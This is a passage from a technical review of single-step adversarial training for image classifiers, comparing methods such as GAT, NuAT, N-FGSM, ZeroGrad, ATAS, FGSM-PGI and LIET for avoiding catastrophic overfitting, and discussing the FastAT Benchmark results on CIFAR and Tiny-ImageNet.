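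Nuclear-norm training (NuAT) uses the same differences but penalises them jointly across a batch. It puts the change in each image's outputs into one row of a matrix and penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. If an attack changes the outputs of two images by (1, 0) and (1, 0), the singular values are √2 and 0, so the penalty is about 1.41. If the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the penalty is 2. GAT's penalty adds up to 2 in both cases. NuAT therefore penalises a batch more when its images' outputs change in different directions.

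Both methods score well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In You and Lee's experiments with a ResNet-18, GAT reached 47.96% under AutoAttack and NuAT 47.70%, compared with 48.33% for ten-step PGD training. Training took 1.45 hours for GAT and 1.36 hours for NuAT. Weaker attacks make GAT look better, and under PGD-50-10 it scored 53.30%, above PGD training's 51.82%. NuAT did less well with a wide network on CIFAR-100, where it scored 16.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.70% for PGD training.

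A constant output is a special case of a linear one, so these penalties should also discourage curvature. But GAT's penalty compares the clean image with only one other point. If the outputs at the two points match, the penalty is zero, even if the loss is much higher between them. Kim and colleagues found this kind of rise in loss in collapsed networks.

### When the attack lowers the loss

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) call an adversarial example abnormal if the attack lowered its loss, as with the image whose loss fell by 0.16 after a full FGSM step. They found a few abnormal examples before the collapse and a sharp increase when it began. They argue that training on these examples distorts the network further, which produces more of them. They penalize both the number of abnormal examples and the change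 in the network's outputs on them. Identifying these examples takes almost no extra computation, because FGSM already computes the clean loss to get the gradient.

Smooth-convergence training, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023 together with weight centralisation, limits the change in loss between successive epochs to discourage the sharp drop in training loss that they had seen at the collapse. It does not constrain the shape of the loss around each image, and it might not prevent a collapse that hardly changes the loss, like the one along Pan's interpolation paths. Still, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

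### A quadratic upper bound on the adversarial loss

You and Lee replace the adversarial loss with an upper bound on it. Let d = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the change in the class scores, p the predicted probabilities on the clean image, and y the correct label written as a vector with a single 1. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the scores, its gradient is p − y, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the scores is at most ½. Taylor's theorem then gives

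$$L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+d^\top(p-y)+\tfrac14\|d\|_2^2$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. All the derivatives in it are with respect to the scores and have a simple closed form, so training doesn't need double backpropagation. The added work is mainly a forward and backward pass on the clean images.

A two-class example shows how the bound differs from the usual loss. Suppose a network gives a clean image the scores (2, 0), with the first class correct, so the loss is 0.13. An attack that changes the scores to (1, 1) raises the loss to 0.69, and the bound is 0.87. An attack that instead changes them to (3, −1) lowers the loss to 0.02, but the bound is 0.39, three times the clean loss. Ordinary FGSM training rewards the network for making the attack lower the loss, whereas the bound penalises large changes in the scores in either direction.

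In principle, that should counteract the collapse. The published results do not test it, because You and Lee kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. These are AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a ResNet-18:

| Training method | Usual loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
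| ELLE-A | 43.52% | 45.51% |
| PGD-10 | 48.33% | 49.91% |

The bound helped PGD-10 about as much as it helped the single-step methods other than RS-FGSM, so most of the gain at this radius is probably unrelated to catastrophic overfitting. You and Lee suggest that RS-FGSM's poor adversarial examples lead the bound to smooth the wrong regions. But clean accuracy also fell from 84.32% to 71.13%, almost exactly the level of Wong and colleagues' early-stopped FGSM networks. The run may have collapsed early, leaving only an undertrained checkpoint to select.

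The gains shrink as the radius grows, because larger changes in the scores make the bound looser. For PGD-10 the improvement was 2.1 points at 4/255 and 0.7 at 16/255. You and Lee's N-FGSM figures at large radii are hard to believe. At 16/255 they report 34.97% under AutoAttack, ten points above their own PGD-10 network, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 20.59%. A second version of the method shifts gradually from the bound to the usual loss to recover clean accuracy, so any protection the bound offers is gone by the end of training.

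### Large radii and long runs

Abad Rocamora and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the penalties at large radii. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. They replaced LLR's search for the worst point with a random point, which makes it cheaper but weaker than the original:

| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 26/255 |
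|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% | 52.49% | – |
| LLR with a random point | 42.18% | 16.92% | 42.81% | – |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% | 44.35% | 10.00% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% | 59.73% | 11.71% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% | 59.21% | 12.25% |
| GAT | – | 0.54% | 78.52% | 0.01% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% | 59.64% | 14.42% |

At 16/255, GAT has high clean accuracy but almost no robustness, which is the usual sign of a collapse. Its good scores at 8/255 are therefore weak evidence of how it performs at larger radii. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, earlier work found the same weakness in NuAT. Adding ELLE-A to GAT raised its robust accuracy at 16/255 to 13.83%, which is good evidence that the missing linearity was part of the problem. At 26/255, the combination reached only 6.56%, which is lower than the accuracy of a network that always gives the same answer.

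The penalties on gradients and loss values prevented the collapse at 16/255, but all of them stayed at least six points below PGD-10. GradAlign and LLR also lost a lot of clean accuracy. GradAlign's clean accuracy varied by 15 points between seeds, so its average includes at least one poor run.

At 26/255, GradAlign scores 10.00%, the same as a constant classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried seven values of λ there, and only λ = 1 avoided both a collapse and a constant output. Too strong a penalty can fail because, when the outputs are constant, the true gradient is zero and any tiny gradient that remains points in an arbitrary direction. GradAlign's penalty is then large even though the loss is flat, while ELLE's correctly goes to zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's successful runs at 24/255 and 32/255 used a lower maximum learning rate, which may explain why they avoided this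 problem. ELLE beat a constant classifier at 26/255, but only by about two points.

Longer training widens the gap between the two methods. GradAlign collapsed at several radii, including 8/255, with a 200-epoch schedule and its default settings, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained for 200 epochs at that radius without a collapse. ELLE stayed stable up to 26/255. It also remained stable for 1,000 epochs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255, with only a gradual decline from robust overfitting.

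ELLE's settings also carried over to a new dataset better than GradAlign's. On CIFAR-100 at 10/255, with the λ chosen for CIFAR-10, ELLE scored 15.88% under AutoAttack and GradAlign scored 0.00%. On ImageNet at 8/255, plain FGSM scored 5.23% under PGD-50-10, ELLE-A scored 12.40%, and N-FGSM, which uses no penalty, scored 13.32%.

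## Changing the noise, clipping, step size and starting point

GAT's penalty fails at large radii, but it can work if the training examples are generated differently. *Make Some Noise* reports that at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, GAT had 1.25% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 27.87% when the same penalty was applied to examples generated by N-FGSM. Many researchers have therefore kept the loss unchanged and altered how the single step produces its examples, by changing the noise, clipping, step size or starting point.

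### One update for four methods

All the basic single-step attacks follow the same formula. They start from a change η, compute the gradient there, take one gradient-sign step and sometimes clip the result:

$$x_{\text{train}} = x + \psi\big[\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y))\big]$$

Here ψ is either clipping or no operation at all. The usual settings are:

| Method | Noise η for each pixel | Step α | Clipping around the clean image |
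|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | ε | Not needed |
| R+FGSM | ε/2 up or down | ε/2 | Not needed |
| RS-FGSM | Uniform between −ε and ε | 1.25ε | Yes, to ±ε |
| N-FGSM | Uniform between −2ε and 2ε | ε | No |

N-FGSM's examples can leave the box. At ε = 8/255, a pixel can move by up to 24 brightness levels, three times the attacker's limit. The method treats the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop, so the attack's box is centered on the noisy image instead of the original.

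### How clipping cancels the gradient step

Suppose ε = 8/255, and the noise has already raised a pixel with a positive gradient by 6 levels. The attack should raise the pixel further. RS-FGSM's step of 10 levels would put it 16 above its original value, but clipping brings it back to 8, so only 2 levels of the step remain. If the noise had raised the pixel by the full 8 levels, clipping would have cancelled the whole step. N-FGSM adds 8 levels to the same 6 and doesn't clip the result to ε, so the pixel ends 14 levels above its original value and the step keeps its full length.

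Averaged over all possible starts, an RS-FGSM step moves such a pixel by 6.9 levels instead of 10. With clipping, wider noise weakens the attack further. A step of 8 levels changes the clipped result by an average of 6 levels when the noise is within ±8, but by only 4 when it is within ±16.

*Make Some Noise* measured this on CIFAR-10 by comparing each full perturbation with its noise alone. Clipping reduced the gradient step's contribution, which made the perturbations more like random noise. It also lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, and the drop was larger with stronger noise.

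### How much noise a step needs

Without clipping, the noise and the step size can vary independently. These are accuracies under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Noise range | Step 0.75ε | Step ε | Step 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5ε | 44.14% | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| ±ε | 44.44% | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| ±2ε | 44.44% | 48.12% | 49.77% |

With noise of ±ε, lengthening the step from 1.25ε to 1.5ε reduced robust accuracy from 49.68% to zero, so a longer step requires stronger noise. As long as training is stable, though, the amount of noise hardly affects accuracy, which is nearly the same for all three noise ranges at a step of ε. The default of ±2ε therefore mainly adds a margin of safety at this radius. The margin matters at larger radii, where weaker noise no longer prevents the collapse.

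Longer steps make the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. With noise of ±2ε, increasing the step from ε to 1.25ε raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points, so N-FGSM keeps the step at ε. Stronger noise affects clean accuracy much less, because moving in a random direction changes the loss far less than moving along the gradient.

The distribution of the noise seems less important than its size. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost the same results as uniform noise, including the collapse at ±0.5ε with the longest step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* uses noise that moves every pixel up or down by half the radius, and reports results comparable to other starts with a suitable step size. R+FGSM uses the same noise and was unreliable in Wong and colleagues' MNIST runs, but the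 dataset and step size both have to be considered before attributing that unreliability to the noise.

### N-FGSM compared with GradAlign

*Make Some Noise* compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 over 30 epochs with three seeds. The costs are relative to plain FGSM, and the accuracies are under PGD-50-10:

| Training method | Relative cost | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 1 | 46.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
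| GradAlign | 3 | 48.14% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign's robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and slightly exceeded it at the larger radii, with a third of the compute. It also did better under AutoAttack at 12/255, where its robust accuracy was 30.45% and GradAlign's was 28.66%. N-FGSM remained stable at 24/255, although its clean accuracy fell to 40.16%.

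N-FGSM trains on perturbations larger than ε, but the larger training radius alone is unlikely to explain its success. In a control experiment, RS-FGSM's robust accuracy against attacks at 8/255 fell from 46.08% to zero when its training radius was raised to 12/255. GradAlign gained 2.5 points of robust accuracy from the same change but lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy.

On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12%, RS-FGSM 16.49% and plain FGSM 0.08%. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at the same radius, RS-FGSM collapsed and plain FGSM did not. This radius is probably near the limit for both RS-FGSM and plain FGSM, so the seed or the schedule determines which one fails. The N-FGSM result also took some tuning, with a step of 4/255, less noise than the default and a modified learning-rate schedule that the researchers had found by accident while debugging.

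N-FGSM also has limits. On SVHN at 12/255, it needed noise of ±3ε, and in Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, it collapsed at 32/255. It doesn't prevent robust overfitting either. On a long schedule at 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56%, without a sudden collapse.

### Longer perturbations without a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. N-FGSM's perturbations are longer than those of plain FGSM. If the noise on each pixel is uniform between −k and k, and independent of the sign of the gradient, the expected squared length over d pixel values is

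$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\text{N-FGSM}}\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{k^2}{3}+\alpha^2\right)$$

With k = 2ε and α = ε, the squared length is 7dε²/3, so the length is about 1.53ε√d. At ε = 8/255, this is equivalent to moving every pixel by 12.2 levels, compared with 8 for FGSM and 7.1 for RS-FGSM. At ε = 12/255, training collapses with FGSM and RS-FGSM but not with the longer perturbation.

Shorter perturbations cannot be the main reason that noise works, even if their length is measured from the noisy image, where the straight-line approximation begins. N-FGSM moves every pixel by ε from the noisy image, as far as plain FGSM moves it from the clean image, but only plain FGSM collapses at 8/255. Length does have some influence, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that shortening the step helps plain FGSM.

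*Make Some Noise* proposes instead that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth during training, and cites earlier theory linking noisy inputs to a penalty on rapid changes in a network's output. A Taylor expansion shows how noise can act as a penalty. For a smooth loss, averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\,L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \frac{k^2}{6}\,\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Training on noisy images therefore discourages positive curvature, and doubling the noise makes this effect four times as strong. The penalty is incomplete, because positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the sum. Noise without a gradient step gave some robustness at small radii and little at larger ones.

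The ablations are good evidence that noise matters, since increasing the step size without noise always led to collapse. The evidence for the smoothing explanation is weaker because it comes mainly from plots of the loss at the end of training, after the FGSM and RS-FGSM networks had collapsed. A network that avoids collapse for any reason would probably have a smoother loss than one that collapsed.

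In another experiment, multiplying the whole RS-FGSM perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1 avoided collapse at every radius tested. It also gave higher robust accuracy than Kim and colleagues' search for the right intermediate step, without the extra forward passes that the search requires.

### Dropping unreliable gradient entries

*ZeroGrad* blames the collapse on near-zero gradient entries, whose signs flip easily, and proposes two ways to leave them out of the step.

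The first method, also called ZeroGrad, computes the gradient at a random starting point, as RS-FGSM does. It then sets the smallest entries, a fraction q of each image's gradient, to zero and takes a step of 2ε along the signs of the rest before clipping. Because that step is long enough to cross the whole box, pixels with large gradients end at an edge, while the others keep their random noise.

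RS-FGSM collapses on CIFAR-10 with a step of 2ε. With q = 0.35, the same step gave 47.55% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255. Sorting the gradient entries adds almost no training time, since a 30-epoch run took 22.6 minutes compared with 22.5 for RS-FGSM.

Leaving out a third of the pixels also shortens the perturbation. ZeroGrad changed pixels by 6.5 levels on average, compared with 6.8 for RS-FGSM with its recommended step. To separate the two effects, *ZeroGrad* shortened RS-FGSM's step to ε, reducing the average change to 6.0 levels. RS-FGSM then reached 45.44% robust accuracy, and no other step size brought it close to the new methods. Choosing which pixels to move therefore gives a better training attack than shortening every move. The comparison is weaker evidence about preventing the collapse, because RS-FGSM with a step of ε does not collapse in this setting.

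The second method, MultiGrad, relies on some small gradient entries having reliable signs. It computes gradients at three random points in the box, keeps only the entries whose signs agree at all three, and takes a step of ε from the clean image. An entry that is positive at 90% of points passes this test 73% of the time, but an entry that is equally likely to be positive or negative still passes 25% of the time.

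MultiGrad needs four forward and four backward passes per batch. It scored 47.85%, slightly more than ZeroGrad, but took 43.9 minutes. PGD-2 took 33.8 minutes and scored 48.43% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs. MultiGrad therefore only makes sense when several processors can compute its three gradients at once.

The main difficulty with ZeroGrad is choosing q. If q is too small, training collapses, and if it is too large, the attack loses useful pixels. The main experiments used 0.35 on CIFAR-10, 0.45 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN, where much of each image is background. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a q of 0.3 reached 48.00% robust accuracy, slightly better than 0.35. One way to avoid a search is to start with a small q and, whenever the network collapses, return to the previous epoch's checkpoint and continue with a larger q. On CIFAR-10 this allowed 100 epochs of training, with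 q rising from 0.25 to 0.45, but robust accuracy never exceeded 42.27%.

On SVHN, ZeroGrad scored 39.42% under PGD-50-10 and 30.07% under AutoAttack. That gap of about nine points compares with about four on CIFAR-10, so gradient masking may account for part of the SVHN PGD score. ZeroGrad and MultiGrad also weaken at large radii. In the comparison in *Make Some Noise* at 16/255, ZeroGrad scored 13.06% under PGD-50-10, less than half of N-FGSM's 27.67%. MultiGrad averaged 16.35% with a standard deviation of 11.57 points, so at least one run must have done very badly.

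### A step size for each image

N-FGSM and ZeroGrad use one step size for all images, although images with large gradients tend to collapse first. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* gives these images shorter steps. The method, ATAS, keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient length and sets

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v}}$$

On CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. The step is 16/255 for an image with a gradient close to zero, 8/255 for a gradient of length 0.01, and 4/255 for a gradient of length 0.03. The attack already computes the gradient, so the rule adds no forward or backward passes.

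A short step from a random start would rarely reach the edge of the box. ATAS therefore starts from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch, so the perturbation can build up over several epochs. This idea comes from ATTA, an earlier method with a fixed step size. When training randomly crops or flips an image, it transforms the stored perturbation in the same way. It also resets all the perturbations every few epochs.

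With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ATAS reached 45.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and ATTA reached 42.51%. Both took 0.30 hours, compared with 0.22 for RS-FGSM. Since ATAS and ATTA differ only in the step size, the adaptive rule accounts for the gain of nearly three points. The rule also worked without stored perturbations. In a wide residual network with random starts, it prevented the collapse even though its average step was 10.8/255, while RS-FGSM collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255. Which images get the long steps evidently matters more than the average step size.

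ATAS has to store a perturbation for every training image. On ImageNet, these would not fit in memory at full resolution, so ATAS shrinks them from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 and enlarges them when needed. This cuts storage by a factor of 49. Its step-size rule also depends on the absolute size of the gradients, and c had to be ten times as large on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, results changed little when c or γ varied around their defaults. A proof that ATAS converges faster than ATTA assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the image, but neural networks satisfy neither condition.

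Other researchers use different signals to choose the perturbation strength. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) set the step size with a similarity measure to avoid an excessive total perturbation. N-FGSM shows that a large total perturbation is not harmful in itself, so any benefit of their method must depend on how the perturbation is divided between noise and gradient step. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, vary the strength with the network's confidence on each image. They also consider clean accuracy, which falls further as the radius grows.

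### Starting from earlier perturbations

PGD-2 is FGSM with an informed start, because its first step supplies the starting point for the second. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noticed that PGD-2 stayed stable in an experiment where plain FGSM collapsed at epoch 20 and RS-FGSM at epoch 74. In both collapses, the share of adversarial training examples that fooled the network dropped sharply. They wanted a start as good as PGD-2's without computing the extra gradient, so they reused perturbations from earlier in training.

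Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions. The first starts from the previous batch's perturbations, as free adversarial training does, and the second from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch. The third, FGSM-MEP, also keeps a running sum of each pixel's gradient signs over all epochs:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m)\big]$$

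where g is the current gradient and η is the start for the next epoch. The decay factor μ determines how much the past counts. Suppose a pixel's gradient was positive in three epochs and is negative in the fourth. With μ = 0.8, the sum goes from 2.44 to 0.95 and the next start still moves up. With μ = 0.3, it goes from 1.39 to −0.58 and the start moves down. For any μ below one half, the latest sign outweighs all the earlier ones together, and the formula gives the same start as simply reusing the previous epoch's perturbation.

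FGSM-PGI also penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and at the finished example. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all three versions took 73 minutes:

| Starting point | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Previous batch | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch | 47.94% | 46.83% |
| Running sum of signs | 49.00% | 49.00% |

The choice of starting point changes the final result by about two points. The penalty and the longer schedule probably contribute more. Wong and colleagues also started from the previous batch's perturbation, but they trained without the penalty and for fewer epochs, and reached 42.37% under PGD-50-10. Jia and colleagues' version reached 53.2% under 50-step PGD.

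*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) instead uses a second network, a generator, to produce each image's starting perturbation from the clean image and its gradient. This method doesn't need to store old perturbations, but training has to compute the extra gradient and run the generator for every batch.

*Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* introduces FGSM-PCO, which treats the min-max objective as a bi-level problem, with the attack as the inner level and training as the outer one. In this view, catastrophic overfitting is a failure of the inner level, which the method tries to prevent. It succeeded on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but on Tiny-ImageNet it reached 59.67% clean accuracy and only 11.24% under AutoAttack.

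A better starting point does not prevent catastrophic overfitting at large radii. Even with a seven-step PGD start, He and colleagues' training collapsed at 16/255, and FGSM-MEP fails at 12/255.

### One starting perturbation for many images

Random cropping and flipping complicate FGSM-PGI because the image in each epoch differs slightly from the one used to compute the stored perturbation. In *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Pan, Li and Yao concluded that the method actually builds a universal perturbation, one that fools the network on many inputs. Here the inputs are all the shifted and flipped copies of one image.

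They tested this by computing perturbations for original images and adding them to altered copies. FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect on the copies. FGSM-PGI's starting perturbations worked about equally well on both, and better on the copies than the other two. If a start need not fit its image exactly, many images can share one, and Pan and colleagues tried three ways of sharing:

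- FGSM-UAP uses a single perturbation for the whole dataset.
- FGSM-CUAP uses one for each class.
- FGSM-FUAP uses a small extra network to assign each image to one of a fixed number of perturbations, based on the features in the main network's second-to-last layer. There are 50 perturbations for CIFAR-10 and 300 for Tiny-ImageNet.

All three update their perturbations with a running sum of gradient signs and keep FGSM-PGI's output penalty. They need far less storage. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. At four bytes per value, one stored array takes about 0.6 GB, and FGSM-MEP needs two, for the starts and for the sums. Pan and Yao's measurements agree with this estimate:

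| Training method | Training time on CIFAR-10 | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 s | 1.39 GB |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB |
| FGSM-PCO | 2,997 s | 2.54 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 2,552 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-CUAP | 2,706 s | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-FUAP | 2,928 s | 1.40 GB |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |

Sharing saves the extra 1.1 GB with almost no loss of robustness in the benchmark. That amount is small for CIFAR-10 but grows with the number and size of the images. The methods with informed starts are all slower than N-FGSM. Their starts require no additional gradient, but the output penalty takes extra time, and FGSM-FUAP also has to run its assignment network.

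### Removing label information

LIET, the last method in the table, builds on He and colleagues' finding that a collapsed network can predict the label from the perturbation computed against it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* found that, after a collapse, a perturbation computed on one image can also make other images more likely to be classified with the label used to compute it.

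A plain grey image works as the source. It has no content, so an FGSM perturbation computed on it for a label such as "truck" depends only on the network and the label. The transfer was clear in networks trained at 16/255 and weak in those trained at 8/255. The transferred perturbation resembles the reusable trigger that the backdoor account predicts.

LIET computes one grey-image perturbation for each class and recomputes it every 10 batches on CIFAR-10. It adds or subtracts the class's perturbation from each training image with equal probability, then takes the FGSM step from there. Because the choice is random, the sign of the perturbation no longer indicates the label. LIET also replaces a random part of the perturbation with noise, smooths the training labels unevenly across classes, and penalises differences between the predicted probabilities on clean and adversarial images. It stores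 only one perturbation per class and takes 1.31 times as long as FGSM.

In LIET's own comparison on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to about 0.1% or less for FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP, compared with 25.22% for LIET and 22.50% for N-FGSM. But at this radius LIET adopts N-FGSM's main features, starting noise of up to ±2ε and no clipping, which probably explain much of its stability.

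It is also unclear how much the label patterns contribute at 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* combined a differently shaped gradient step with a random start, no clipping around the clean image and an output penalty. Its method did not remove label information, but it scored 49.62% under AutoAttack, close to LIET's 49.99%, and took 1.42 times as long as FGSM.

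## How close single-step training comes to multi-step training

Researchers who propose a single-step method usually test it with their own network, schedule and tuning, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove most of these differences. At 8/255, the best single-step methods in the benchmark come within half a point of PGD training and take less than half the time. Experiments at other radii suggest that 8/255 is close to the largest radius at which single-step training does this well, because the gap grows quickly as the radius increases.

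### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao benchmarked 18 single-step methods, free training and PGD training by rewriting them all in one codebase. They used each method to train an 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs on only the original training images, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, label smoothing and image augmentation. Public leaderboards, by contrast, rank networks of very different sizes, some of them trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so a high rank there may have little to do with the training method.

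After each run, the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 or 2,000 held-out images and tests it with AutoAttack. These are the means and standard deviations over three seeds for some of the methods:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 s |
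| PGD, no averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 s |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 s |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 s | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 s |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15% | 2,876 s | 22.06 ± 0.08% | 11.33 ± 0.06% | 14,383 s |
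| RS-FGSM with smooth convergence | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 s | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 10,000 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 s |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 s |

PGD training with averaged weights is the most robust method on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, NuAT comes within 0.4 points of it and takes 42% as long, while LIET comes within 0.5 points and takes 37% as long. Both gaps are larger than variation between seeds would explain. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET beats PGD training with averaged weights by 0.1 points, which is about one standard error, so the two are effectively tied.

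LIET gains robustness but loses clean accuracy on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, it classified 50.47% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.62% for averaged PGD training. FGSM-PGI balances the two better, staying within about one percentage point of PGD training on both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. But its stored perturbations raised peak memory on Tiny-ImageNet to 18.57 GB, about four times as much as PGD training used.

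NuAT and GAT do well on CIFAR-10 but badly on Tiny-ImageNet. NuAT's network classified only 26.63% of clean images correctly there, probably because its penalty kept the outputs too constant for the network to learn the classes. GAT's network reached 57.33% on clean images but had little robustness.

NuAT's failure looks more like a tuning problem than a limit of the method. Pan used a similar nuclear-norm penalty with a second penalty on output differences. A nuclear-norm weight of 4, which worked on CIFAR-10, gave 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. With weights of 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1 on Tiny-ImageNet, the results rose to 27.15% and 20.47%, though Pan also adjusted the second penalty on CIFAR-100.

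GradAlign trained faster than PGD on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took a quarter longer to train than PGD and was 1.9 points less robust. There is therefore little reason to use it at this radius on larger images.

Small differences in training time mean little. LIET took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,344 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images. RS-FGSM with smooth convergence, which limits the change in loss between epochs, finished slightly sooner on CIFAR-10 than plain RS-FGSM, even though plain RS-FGSM requires less computation. N-FGSM trained 3.6 times as fast as averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 times as fast on Tiny-ImageNet, although Pan and Yao conclude that the time advantage of single-step methods narrows on Tiny-ImageNet.

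### What the benchmark scores hide

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 18 single-step methods beat the version of PGD training without weight averaging, but none beats the version with it. Weight averaging improves PGD training by 6.2 points. The averaged version is the fair comparison because the single-step networks in the benchmark also use averaged weights, and the best single-step methods roughly tie with it.

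Poorly tuned multi-step baselines have made single-step methods look better in other comparisons too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PGD-2 networks at 8/255 in three ways. With a random start and steps of half the radius, the networks reached 45.06% accuracy under PGD-50-10. Lengthening the steps to the full radius raised this to 48.07%, and keeping the short steps but starting from the clean image gave 48.43%. GradAlign reached 47.58%, about 2.5 points above the first version but below the other two.

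The choice of test attack can also reverse the ranking. Under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, seven single-step methods score higher than averaged PGD training. LIET leads by 1.8 points, and the narrowest lead is 0.01 points. Under AutoAttack, all seven score lower than averaged PGD training. PGD tests therefore overstate robustness more for these single-step networks than for PGD-trained ones.

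Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 collapses in the released logs, about one in six of the 63 runs. The scores don't show them because they come from the best checkpoint of the averaged weights. Anyone can select a checkpoint this way, but it requires saving checkpoints and regularly running a multi-step attack during training. Someone who trained to the end and used the final weights would sometimes get a network with no robustness.

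Pan and Yao, who wrote the benchmark, also have a stake in its results. Both helped develop LIET and the three FGSM-UAP methods, which take four of the top six places among single-step methods on CIFAR-10. They also wrote the code for the competing methods, and people usually know best how to set up their own methods. The top six are within 0.7 points of one another, so modest differences in tuning could change their order. Pan and Yao have released their code, settings and results, so other groups can check them.

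Pan's later method, which resets collapsed weights to their running average, matches averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. It takes about half as long. Pan tuned the penalty weights with small sweeps on each dataset, which could account for some of the narrow lead on CIFAR-100.

### The gap at larger radii

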